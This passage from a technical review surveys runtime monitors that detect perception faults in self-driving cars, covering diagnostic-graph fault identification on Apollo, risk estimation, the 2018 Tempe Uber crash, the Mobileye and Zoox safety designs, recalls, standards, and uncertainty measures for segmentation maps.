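Such problems can take very long to solve in general, but a perception stack has only tens to hundreds of possible faults. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if there are at most κ faults. With more faults, the smallest explanation can be dangerously wrong. In the second row of the table, the smallest explanation is a LiDAR ghost, even if a real cyclist is ahead. The algorithm can reject the only correct list, as can the majority vote that Aslam and colleagues describe.

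The probabilistic algorithm allows for tests that sometimes miss a fault or raise a false alarm. In the model that the researchers recommend, called Noisy-OR, each test has a probability d of revealing a given fault and a probability a of failing although that component is healthy. The probability that the test passes is a product with one factor for each component it checks:

P(pass) = product of (1 − d) for each faulty component and (1 − a) for each healthy one

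With the invented values d = 0.9 and a = 0.05, a test of two components passes 90% of the time when both are healthy, and 9.5% of the time when one is faulty. For each combination of faults, the algorithm multiplies these probabilities for all tests by how often each fault normally occurs, then selects the combination with the highest result. The software represents the problem as a factor graph. It finds the best combination exactly if the graph has no loops, and usually finds a good approximation otherwise.

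Suppose the camera detector is faulty 10% of the time and the other two components 2% of the time each. If the camera–LiDAR test fails and the camera–fusion test passes, the probabilities are as follows:

| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| No fault, and the failed test is a false alarm | 77% |
| LiDAR detector faulty | 15% |
| Camera detector faulty | 8% |
| Camera detector and fusion module both faulty | 0.02% |

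The algorithm would therefore report no fault. It also rates the most dangerous explanation, that both components are faulty, as almost impossible. This is partly because Noisy-OR treats two faults as two separate chances for the test to fail, which leaves the test only a 1% chance of passing. In reality, if the camera list and the fused list both lack the cyclist, they agree and the test passes. The framework allows other probability tables that could represent this, but an engineer or a training procedure would have to supply them.

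The learning-based approach uses graph neural networks, and the researchers tried four published designs. Each possible fault and each test result becomes a node that starts with a few numbers, such as how often that fault occurred in the training data. Over several rounds, the network updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, then classifies each fault as present or absent.

For the probabilistic and learned methods, κ gives no useful guarantee, because any test result can occur by chance. The paper instead limits the average number of mistakes, meaning faults wrongly reported as present or absent. If N is the number of possible faults and W the number of labelled samples, then with probability 1 − δ

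expected mistakes ≤ average mistakes in the samples + N · √(ln(2/δ) / (2W))

This holds for any algorithm, but only if the samples are independent and resemble the conditions in which the car will drive.

### The Apollo experiment

The researchers tested all these methods on version 7 of Baidu's Apollo software in the LGSVL driving simulator. They monitored a camera detector, a LiDAR detector, a radar detector and a fusion module. Each of the four modules' outputs could fail in three ways: it could miss an object or report one that wasn't there, place an object more than 2.5 m from its true position, or give it the wrong class. These 12 possible output failures, plus one possible fault in each module, made 16 in total.

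Each of the six pairs of outputs had three tests, for a total of 18. The tests covered only the area visible to both sensors and within 5 m of a drivable lane. The test for missed objects compared the number of objects on the two lists. If the camera detector missed the cyclist and reported a nonexistent object nearby, the numbers would match and this test would pass. The position test would probably fail instead, but it would indicate the wrong kind of fault.

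The ten scenarios covered different times of day, rain and fog. They included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck in the car's lane, and two turkeys on the road. The simulator supplied the true positions of all objects. The software ran the tests every 0.3 seconds, which produced 1,650 samples, and the researchers used 165 of them for the final evaluation.

They compared the methods with two simple baselines. One marks as faulty everything that a failed test checks. The other ranks the modules by reliability, with radar first, then fusion, LiDAR and camera, and marks only the less reliable of the two modules that a failed test checks.

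| Method | Identification accuracy, all faults | Identification accuracy, outputs | Detection accuracy, outputs | Detection accuracy, modules | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 88.5% | 64.8% | 0.8 ms |
| Best graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 92.8% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 64.2% | 0.6 ms |
| Baseline with reliability ranking | 92.4% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0.1 ms |
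| Deterministic | 91.1% | 93.7% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 3.3 ms |
| Simple baseline | 84.8% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0.1 ms |

The factor graph identified faults best, but it beat the ranked baseline by less than one percentage point overall. The paper's text lists the factor graph's overall accuracy as 96.7%, but that figure covers only outputs.

Accuracy also makes all the methods look better than they are, because most possible faults are absent most of the time. The paper reports 85% precision and 67% recall for the factor graph. Together with the accuracy figures, these imply that the factor graph found 98 of 146 output faults and raised 17 false alarms. The 165 samples contained 1,980 chances for an output fault, so a monitor that never reported a fault would have been 92.6% accurate. The deterministic algorithm barely beat that figure, and the simple baseline fell below it.

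For detection, the simple methods were at least as good as the factor graph. The deterministic algorithm and both baselines report a fault whenever any test fails, whereas the factor graph may treat a failed test as a false alarm. On outputs, the factor graph made 146 correct decisions and the simple methods made 147, but on modules the simple methods did much better. The experiment counted a module as faulty exactly when its output was faulty, so the factor graph's results for modules and outputs should always agree, but they differed in at least 39 of the 165 samples. Antonante and colleagues recommend the factor graph for identification and a simple baseline for detection.

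Comparing two successive moments helped less than one might expect from the theory. The factor graph's overall identification accuracy rose only from 93.3% to 93.6%. The deterministic algorithm's fell from 91.1% to 89.3%, although its detection accuracy rose to 93.3%.

The formal guarantees are weak here. The deterministic algorithm in the experiment assumed Weaker-OR tests, for which the graph's diagnosability is 0. It would be 3 with Weak-OR tests and 5 with OR tests. The factor graph made about 1.1 mistakes per sample. With 165 samples and 95% confidence, the statistical guarantee adds 1.7 to this, for a limit of 2.8 mistakes out of 16. That limit is too optimistic, because samples taken 0.3 seconds apart in the same scenario are not independent. The paper also does not mention keeping the training and test scenarios separate.

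Identifying the faulty module mainly helps engineers, who have more time and data after a failure than the car has on the road. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to examine a recording of a failed Apollo run and find first the responsible module, then the faulty code. On real bugs, its top five suggestions included the right part of the code in 77.8% of cases. The tool needs a known failure to start from, so it cannot give warnings while the car is driving.

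### An alarm seven seconds before a collision

In a scenario not used for training, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera detector did not, so the check comparing their outputs failed. The factor graph identified the camera's miss 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 m/s and would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten more runs in varied light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

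These figures show that the car had time to brake, but the monitor was not connected to the brakes and did not prevent any accident. The paper leaves the response to an alarm for future work.

The alarm also stopped briefly as the car approached. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's, but the LiDAR and camera detectors missed it. Their lists agreed, so no test failed. A car that resumed normal driving whenever the alarm ended would have sped up again with the deer still ahead. The researchers suggest a test that keeps earlier detections and flags the deer's sudden disappearance as implausible.

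### Ranking failures by risk to the planned path

Perception errors are so frequent that a car could hardly drive if it stopped for every one. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates how much each failure endangers the car on its planned path.

Suppose the identification step concludes that the camera has missed a cyclist whom the radar has found. The software builds a plausible version of the scene that includes her, next to the perceived version without her. For each version, a prediction network generates 1,000 possible futures, taking the car's planned path into account. Each future receives a cost, which is higher when the car comes dangerously close to another road user. If A is the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in the plausible scene, the relative scenario risk is

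P(B > θ, given that A ≤ θ)

The threshold θ adapts to the scene. In the best-performing variant, 99% of the futures in the perceived scene have a cost below θ. If another car cuts in sharply and the software perceives it correctly, the costs are high in both versions of the scene. An error in a distant cyclist's speed then adds little risk and does not trigger the alarm.

The two costs are related, because most of the scene is the same in both versions. The researchers therefore calculate a lower limit for the risk that holds whatever the relationship is:

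lowest possible risk = 1 − (share of plausible futures with a cost of at most θ) / 0.99

If 5% of the plausible futures stay at or below θ, the risk is at least 95%. The alarm threshold is 90%.

A margin for sampling error then makes the estimate more cautious. With 1,000 futures and the paper's confidence level of 90%, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. Adding it to 99% gives more than 100%, so the formula provides no guarantee for the best-performing version. Applied literally, the formula would never raise an alarm, so the program must handle this case differently. A guarantee at this setting would take about 15,000 futures per scene.

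The researchers designed 100 scenarios with perception failures in the nuPlan simulator, and 24 of them ended in a collision. Their monitor raised an alarm in 22 of those 24 and in 5 of the 76 harmless scenarios. A worst-case method, which assumes that all road users steer towards a collision, caught 23 of the collisions but also raised an alarm in 71 harmless scenarios. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall (1 is perfect), was 0.86 for the new monitor, 0.39 for the worst-case method and 0.43 for a simpler comparison of collision probabilities.

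The first alarm came an average of 4.7 seconds before the collision (median 3.0 seconds). Each estimate took an average of 0.29 seconds on a powerful desktop computer, and about three quarters of that time went to predicting the futures.

This is a good result for the risk calculation, but the researchers tested it with nearly perfect information. They assumed that the identification step had worked, and built the plausible scenes from the true positions and speeds with a little noise added. In a real car, the factor graph might wrongly label the LiDAR's detection of the cyclist a false positive. The plausible scene would then omit the cyclist, and the estimated risk would be low. The paper leaves a test of the complete system for future work.

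*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) provides independent evidence that perception errors and driving errors are different. Cong and Luong ran the same detector at low and high image resolution and compared the resulting driving decisions. In one test on nuScenes recordings, the higher resolution changed the quality of the braking decision in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across several datasets and planners, 34% to 62% of the changes that mattered made the decision worse. In one frame, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but the software mistakenly placed the bus in the car's path and the car braked hard. A monitor that restores missed objects in the wrong positions could cause the same problem.

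### Shared causes and single networks

Diagnosability counts faults, but a single cause can produce several. Low sun might make the camera and LiDAR detectors miss the same cyclist, and the fusion module would then miss her too. The Apollo graph also counts a module and its output separately, so every failed detector uses up at least two faults. Even with Weak-OR tests, its limit of 3 therefore covers only one failed detector at a time. (How much such shared causes weaken a set of monitors is a separate calculation.)

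When all components make the same error, it helps to add one that fails for different reasons, like the radar in the deer scenario, but not to add more tests between the existing ones. Engineers can look for shared errors by deliberately corrupting sensor data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a toolkit with 94 ways to corrupt camera, LiDAR and radar data, including several faults at once. The toolkit records the cause and severity for every frame, so engineers can measure how quickly a monitor reacts to each type of fault.

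When a single network turns all sensor data directly into an object list or a driving path, the method can compare only that network's successive outputs, and these agree if the network misses a cyclist in every frame. Antonante and colleagues expect comparisons over time to provide useful information for networks that combine the sensor data early, but they do not test this. Engineers could also add a separate detector just for comparison, much as the Intel and Simplex designs do.

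Another option is to predict what the tests should show. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) object that diagnostic graphs need redundant sensors, which can be costly. Their method works with a single chain of processing steps. One of their tests counts the recognisable points in a camera image. From the robot's estimated position and a map of known points, the software calculates how many there should be if everything works, and how many if a sensor is damaged or visibility is poor. It then compares the actual count with each prediction.

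If several explanations remain possible, the robot can move so that their predictions differ more. The researchers demonstrated this with a simulated space robot that turned to get a more informative view, and they assumed that only one fault occurs at a time. A car has less freedom to do this because it cannot turn away from its lane whenever a better view would help the monitor.

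## Checks in vehicles on public roads

Researchers tested the monitors described so far in simulators, on recorded drives or at low speed on closed sites. Much of the evidence from public roads comes from crash investigations. One of the most detailed is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

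### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving a Volvo XC90 through Tempe, Arizona, at 72 km/h. An operator in the car was supposed to watch the road. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 63 km/h and killed her.

The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away, and the software tracked her until the collision. The table shows how the software classified her and what path it predicted for her. The last column applies the braking formula from the cyclist example, with the same 0.3-second delay, as if she were standing in the car's lane.

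| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.9 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays in place | 2.1 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane | 2.9 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two | 3.0 to 4.4 m/s² |
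| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place | 4.5 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane | 4.7 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays in place, partly in the car's lane | 8.6 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 11.3 m/s² |

The predictions were wrong because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed. Without those positions, it could not detect that the pedestrian was moving sideways. It instead used the typical behaviour of the new class, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

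When the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane, the software planned to steer around her. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late to steer.

### Braking that Uber had delayed or switched off

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but received no alert.

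After the one-second suppression, the car braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, as it did in Tempe. Even without the suppression, the limits would have ruled out full braking, because reaching 7 m/s² at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but criticised Uber for combining it with a rule against braking when this could only soften an impact.

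The XC90 also had Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber's setup switched off whenever the car drove itself. The companies said this was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the real car was travelling at about 70 km/h at that point, slightly above the 69 km/h design limit of Volvo's pedestrian function. In a more independent track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard XC90 travelling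 at the speed of the Tempe car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### Which monitor could have acted

A monitor that checks only for obstacles missing from the object list, such as the Intel grid or Perception Simplex, would probably have raised no alarm, because the woman was on the list.

The changes in how the system classified her were a better warning sign. Her classification changed 5.2, 4.2 and 3.8 seconds before impact, so a monitor that flags three changes within two seconds would have raised an alarm when braking at 3 m/s² could still have prevented the collision. The car could then have slowed down or planned for her to move in any direction. Whether such a rule is practical depends on how often the system also reclassifies harmless objects, which the investigators did not measure.

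A monitor could also track an object's position regardless of its class. At a walking pace of 1.5 m/s, the pedestrian would have moved about 2 m between 5.2 and 3.9 seconds before impact, but the software twice predicted during that time that she would stay in place. An independent emergency brake would have acted much later, but Volvo's simulation suggests that even 1.4 seconds before impact could have been early enough.

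The operator was the only remaining check, and the NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. While the car was moving, she looked down at the centre console 34% of the time. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They also blamed Uber's weak supervision of its operators. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash.

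After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second suppression and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 m/s³. It also moved its radars to another frequency, kept Volvo's emergency braking active and worked with Volvo on which system takes priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop.

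The Tempe crash involved an automated driving system under test, but other fatal crashes involved driver assistance, which requires the driver to watch the road at all times. Tesla cars using Autopilot hit lorries crossing their path in Williston and Delray Beach, Florida, in 2016 and 2019 respectively. Another hit a damaged crash barrier in Mountain View, California, five days after the Tempe crash. None of the three cars braked for the obstacle, so a check for missed obstacles is more relevant to these crashes than to the one in Tempe.

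### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies chips and software for driver assistance and automated driving, has published a rule for combining three systems. A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake, but not when the systems place a lane in three slightly different positions, because no two of them agree exactly.

Mobileye therefore gives the systems different tasks. The primary predicts where the lane is, and the guardian only checks whether that prediction is valid. If the check passes, the car uses the primary's prediction. Otherwise, it uses a prediction from a separate fallback system.

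A wrong result requires at least two of the three systems (primary, guardian and fallback) to fail, provided the software that switches between them works. If only the primary fails, the guardian rejects its prediction and the fallback takes over. If only the guardian fails, it may reject a good prediction, but the fallback then supplies another good one. If only the fallback fails, the car never uses its output.

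Mobileye states that if each system fails with a probability of at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined error is of the order of ε². When each probability is exactly ε, the result is wrong if the primary and guardian both fail, or if the fallback fails together with exactly one of them:

P(wrong) = ε² + 2ε²(1 − ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³

If each system fails once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails about three times in a million. A two-out-of-three majority gives the same result.

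This calculation assumes independence, and the theorem provides no test of that assumption. Nagao and Machida's camera detectors, for example, were wrong together almost three times as often as independent detectors would have been. Heavy rain or an unusual object could also affect different types of sensor at once.

Mobileye gives an example of the decision to brake in which a camera is the primary, radar is the guardian and LiDAR is the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car does what they indicate, and if they disagree, it follows the LiDAR. If both the camera and radar miss the half-hidden cyclist, the car therefore ignores the LiDAR, even if the LiDAR has detected her. The Clausthal voter has the same weakness.

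Braking whenever any single sensor triggers it would avoid that problem. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a trade report on a talk at the CES technology show in 2025, reports the company's objection that this would triple the probability of unnecessary braking. Mobileye's rule reduces both misses and unnecessary braking because one mistaken sensor cannot determine the outcome alone.

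The fallback also differs from the simple controller in Sha's Simplex architecture. Sha's guarantee requires that engineers have verified the controller. Mobileye's theorem assumes only that the fallback rarely fails, so its strength depends on measured failure rates.

Mobileye defines a critical perception failure as one that will lead to an accident. This definition excludes harmless misses but makes failures hard to count on the road, because someone has to decide whether an undetected cyclist would have been hit if she or the driver had acted differently.

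### Zoox's collision checker

According to *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (Zoox, 2026), cars from Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, have a collision-checking layer that uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the planned path is safe, and intervenes if it is not. By contrast, the Safety Force Field from the chip company NVIDIA is a layer within motion planning that blocks unacceptable actions. Like RSS, it needs a correct description of the surroundings.

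An earlier job advertisement from Zoox describes in more detail a collision avoidance system that runs in parallel with the main software, processes raw sensor data and checks the intended path for imminent collisions. The system combines geometric algorithms with deep learning, as Intel's 2022 monitor does, but the advertisement does not explain which takes precedence.

As in Perception Simplex, using raw data protects the checker from errors in the main software's early processing steps. However, according to the advertisement, this data comes from the vehicle's own sensors. If the main software uses the same sensors, dirt or smoke could impair both systems.

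A checker that uses its own perception to check the path, instead of checking the object list, also does not have to accept the main software's predictions. In Tempe, the object list contained the woman, but the software predicted her movement wrongly. A checker would still have had to predict her movement itself, because she entered the car's lane only about 1.5 seconds before impact.

Zoox also applied for a patent on this kind of design. *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022) describes a secondary system that validates the primary one and can control the vehicle to avoid collisions. The application describes a design Zoox wanted to protect, and its robotaxis may work differently.

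Zoox also analyses how well redundancy and onboard monitors handle single faults, and it inserts faults into the software and hardware to test the response. EVMagz, a trade publication, reports that the robotaxi can pull over safely after a battery or power converter fails. These measures make the vehicle fail-operational for such faults, but they cannot reveal that a working detector has missed a person.

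Remote staff have a smaller role than in the Connected Dependability Cage. They can suggest or approve a route when the robotaxi sends a request for help, but they never drive it, and the vehicle still makes every driving decision. The company includes possible mistakes by remote staff in its risk estimate.

That estimate combines the risks from software, hardware and operations into an expected number of miles per collision, injury and death. Zoox checks it against a target before every safety-relevant change. The estimate draws on simulations and real driving data, and Zoox also stages difficult perception scenes on closed courses. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that the framework reflects Zoox's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

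The simulations matter because the fleet has driven only about 3 million miles. Even zero deaths over that distance would rule out only rates above roughly one death per million miles, at 95% confidence. US drivers average about one death per 80 million miles, so mileage alone cannot yet show that Zoox is safer by this measure.

### Recalls over perception and prediction errors

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, publishes recall documents. These provide some evidence beyond the companies' marketing, although the manufacturers write much of their content.

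Several Zoox recalls concern the kinds of error that monitors are meant to catch. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a robotaxi stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s while a person lies on the ground right beside it. In rare cases, the vehicle could lose track of the person and drive off. Zoox argued that the risk did not arise at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and notifies remote staff. That system helps only after a collision. A monitor that stores earlier detections could act sooner by keeping the car still until it confirms that the person has left. Antonante and colleagues suggested a similar test after their simulated car lost track of a deer.

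NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* covers a prediction error. At more than 40 mph (64 km/h), the software could predict with too much confidence that a car edging out of a driveway would enter the robotaxi's lane. If the car stopped instead, the robotaxi might already have planned its path around the wrong prediction and might react too late. As in Tempe, the software had detected the object, so a check for missed obstacles would not find the error.

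In July 2026, Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) reports that one had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. Zoox released new software on 15 July, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*. A check for solid obstacles is poorly suited to this hazard. Perception Simplex, for example, excludes smoke from its guarantee. A monitor for the driving situation would suit it better because it could stop the car when visibility falls or emergency crews are working ahead, even if the lane looks free.

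A false alarm has also contributed to a collision. According to an account published by NHTSA, a Zoox test car in San Francisco in April 2024 wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle that was passing between lanes. The car braked unnecessarily hard, and the motorcycle hit it from behind. The account attributes the mistake to the automated driving software without specifying whether the main system or the collision checker made it. Either way, the incident supports ISO's view that unnecessary braking can be hazardous.

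The total number of crashes is less informative about perception. The Next Web reports that NHTSA had recorded 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, but many of these may have been other drivers' fault. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents, and another vehicle had struck the test car in 33 of them.

### What rules and standards require

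"Monitoring in operation" can mean an onboard monitor that reacts while the car is driving, or a process in which the manufacturer collects data from its fleet and corrects problems later. Rules and standards often address the fleet process in more detail than the onboard monitor.

ISO 21448 calls for manufacturers to watch for new hazards after vehicles enter service. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, also covers safety measures during operation. Neither sets a maximum number of missed objects or false alarms per kilometre. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for how well diagnostics cover hardware faults, but not for missed objects.

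UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, requires the system to check itself for faults and confirm its performance at all times. The regulation gives the example of checking that the system has detected at least one object at its declared range since the vehicle started. This check could reveal a dirty or weakened sensor, but a sensor that passes may still miss later objects.

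The United States relies more on voluntary reporting. NTSB noted that, at the time of the Tempe investigation, NHTSA had set no mandatory safety standards for automated driving systems. NHTSA had guidance on 12 areas of safety, including object detection and fallback to a safe state, but companies did not have to follow it or submit a safety assessment. The investigators recommended that NHTSA require these assessments from companies testing on public roads and set up a process for evaluating them (NHTSA, 2020). Recalls can force a correction, but usually only after a problem has appeared on the road or in a company's tests.

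### Figures the companies do not publish

The Next Web notes that Zoox does not disclose how much safer than human drivers it aims to be or what crash rate it currently estimates. The safety framework also contains no figures on how often the collision checker intervenes, how many of those interventions are unnecessary, or how many objects the main system misses per mile. Mobileye's theorem does not specify the value of ε or how often the company's systems fail together.

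The number of interventions would not be enough to judge a checker, because one that intervenes once every 1,000 km may be catching serious misses or reacting to objects that aren't there. Reviewers can tell which only by examining the recordings. Errors that both systems overlook are even harder to count because they trigger no intervention. To find them, people have to label recorded drives independently of both systems, including long stretches in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

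## Monitors for segmentation maps

A segmentation map gives the class that the network predicts for each pixel. A car on the road has no correct labels to compare this map with, so a monitor has to look for signs of error in the network's probabilities or compare the map with another source of information.

### Uncertainty in a single pixel

For each pixel, the network calculates a raw score for every class it knows. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

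probability of a class = e^(score of that class) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

The pixel's label is the class with the highest probability. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, measure in two ways how close the decision was. Both measures run from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely undecided). If p is the probability of a class and q the number of classes, they are

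entropy = −(sum of p · ln p over all classes) / ln q

margin measure = 1 − highest probability + second-highest probability

Here are two invented pixels from a network with only three classes:

| Road | Person | Wall | Entropy | Margin measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

A monitor that raises an alarm when entropy exceeds 0.5 would flag only the second pixel. If the first pixel actually lies on the cyclist's jacket, its entropy is still 0.10, the same as on real asphalt, because entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability, not whether its answer is right. Unfamiliar objects make this worse because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes, so the network has to classify a sofa on the road as road, person or wall.

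Cheng and colleagues describe a partial remedy called temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 3, the top probabilities in the table fall from 0.98 to 0.70 and from 0.45 to 0.38. In their experiment with a digit classifier, a cut-off of 0.6 then removed many of the clothing pictures and kept the digits. However, two pixels with the same raw scores still get the same result, so the pixel on the jacket passes the check whenever its scores match those of asphalt.

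Running the network several times can also miss errors that the network makes confidently. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compares two ways of doing this on retinal images: switching off random neurons in each run (Monte Carlo dropout) and rotating or flipping the image. Neither method reliably caught bright artefacts that the network confidently took for blood vessels. These are medical images, but a driving network can be just as consistently wrong.

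Pixel uncertainty is also usually high wherever one class meets another, so a simple threshold would flag the outlines of correctly labelled cars.

### Scoring whole segments

Rottmann and colleagues therefore judge whole segments, which are connected regions of pixels with the same predicted class. Their method, called MetaSeg in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019), trains a second, much simpler model to predict whether a segment is real, a task called meta-classification.

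The software divides each segment into an interior and a boundary. A pixel belongs to the interior if all eight of its neighbours are in the same segment. The software then averages the entropy and the margin measure separately over the interior, the boundary and the whole segment, so that normal uncertainty at the edges does not hide uncertainty in the interior. It also records the segment's size and the ratio of its size to its boundary, which is about 15 for a square of 60 by 60 pixels and 1 for a strip one pixel wide. Together with the average class probabilities, these 15 numbers describe the segment.

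Training requires images with correct labels. For each predicted segment, the researchers calculated the overlap with real regions of the same class, as benchmarks do for detector boxes. They adjusted this measure so that a car predicted in two pieces does not count as two poor matches. They then trained a logistic regression to predict whether the overlap is zero and a linear regression to predict its size. On the road, both models take only the network's output as input.

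Rottmann and colleagues tested MetaSeg on 500 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The stronger of their two networks produced 45,194 segments with an interior, and a quarter of these overlapped no real region of their class.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every segment | 74.9% | 50% |
| Average entropy alone | 76.3% | 77.9% |
| MetaSeg | 81.9% | 87.7% |

AUROC is the probability that the method rates a random false segment as more suspicious than a random real one. The 91.55% in the paper's abstract comes from brain scans. MetaSeg found 6,851 of the 11,331 false segments, or 60%. Judging from the accuracy figure, it also rejected about 3,700 real segments, or 11%. Its overlap predictions were typically off by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 for entropy alone.

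These results were clearly better than those from entropy, but a recent test was less encouraging. In *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapted version of MetaSeg on Cityscapes and applied it to ACDC, a dataset of images taken at night or in fog, rain or snow, when a car most needs the monitor. For the segmentation network DeepLab, the AUROC fell from 84.2% on other Cityscapes images to 70.7% on ACDC.

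The researchers also removed the 10% of segments that MetaSeg rated worst in each image. On Cityscapes, 25% of DeepLab's remaining segments were false, and in bad weather more than 57% were. These percentages overstate the problem, because every segment counts equally and some consist of only a few pixels.

A simpler logistic model of segment size, shape and probability did at least as well as MetaSeg. Across three networks and four sets of images, MetaSeg left clearly more false segments in ten of the twelve comparisons and never left fewer, though the difference was never much above one percentage point. MetaSeg beat a ranking by the entropy of the simpler model's forecast, but that ranking is a weak baseline because it keeps segments to which the model assigns a very high probability of being false, since their entropy is low. The test is therefore evidence against this version of MetaSeg,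 but not against scoring segments in general.

### Scoring the whole image

A monitor can also rate the entire map at once. *MetaErr* (2026) trains a second network to predict from an image how well the first network's segmentation will overlap the correct one. Low predicted overlap, for instance in heavy rain, would be a reason to slow down.

It is much less useful for a single missed person. If she fills 1,500 pixels of a two-megapixel image, missing her changes less than 0.1% of the labels. A score that averages the overlap over all classes reacts more strongly, but less so when the network has correctly found several larger pedestrians elsewhere. (The Connected Dependability Cage also checks whole images, but for unfamiliar content.)

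### When there is no segment to score

MetaSeg rates only the segments that the network predicts, so it can flag a falsely predicted person but not a missed one. If the network labels the cyclist as road, her pixels become part of the road segment. Suppose that segment has 300,000 pixels, of which 1,500 are really the cyclist. Its overlap with the true road is still 99.5%, and its average entropy hardly changes. MetaSeg would correctly classify the segment as real, and the car would get no warning about the cyclist. Kang and colleagues exclude such misses from their test because a miss leaves nothing to rate.

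One remedy is to predict rare classes more readily. *MetaFusion* (2019) divides each class probability by how common the class is, then picks the class with the highest result. Suppose road makes up 40% of all pixels and people 1%, and the network gives a pixel a probability of 0.90 for road and 0.10 for person. The results are 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25 for road and 0.10 / 0.01 = 10 for person, so the label changes from road to person.

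This rule produces many false person segments, so MetaFusion uses a MetaSeg-style classifier to discard the additional segments that look wrong. The classifier also uses a segment's surroundings, which helps it reject misplaced objects. The second step can undo the first, because discarding a real person restores the original miss. The rule also fails for confident errors, such as the jacket pixel in the earlier table, where road still wins by 2.45 to 1.

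### Detecting unknown objects

Another remedy is to search the road for anything that doesn't belong there. In *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022) train the network to give high entropy on unfamiliar objects, which makes the pixel measure above more useful. However, engineers must supply examples of unfamiliar objects, and those the car encounters may look different.

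PixOOD needs no such examples. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A general-purpose vision network turns each small patch of the image into a list of numbers. During training, the software summarises each known class in 1,000 typical patches. On the road, it checks how strongly a new patch scores for each class and how far it is from the nearest typical patch. The patch counts as anomalous if it fits no known class.

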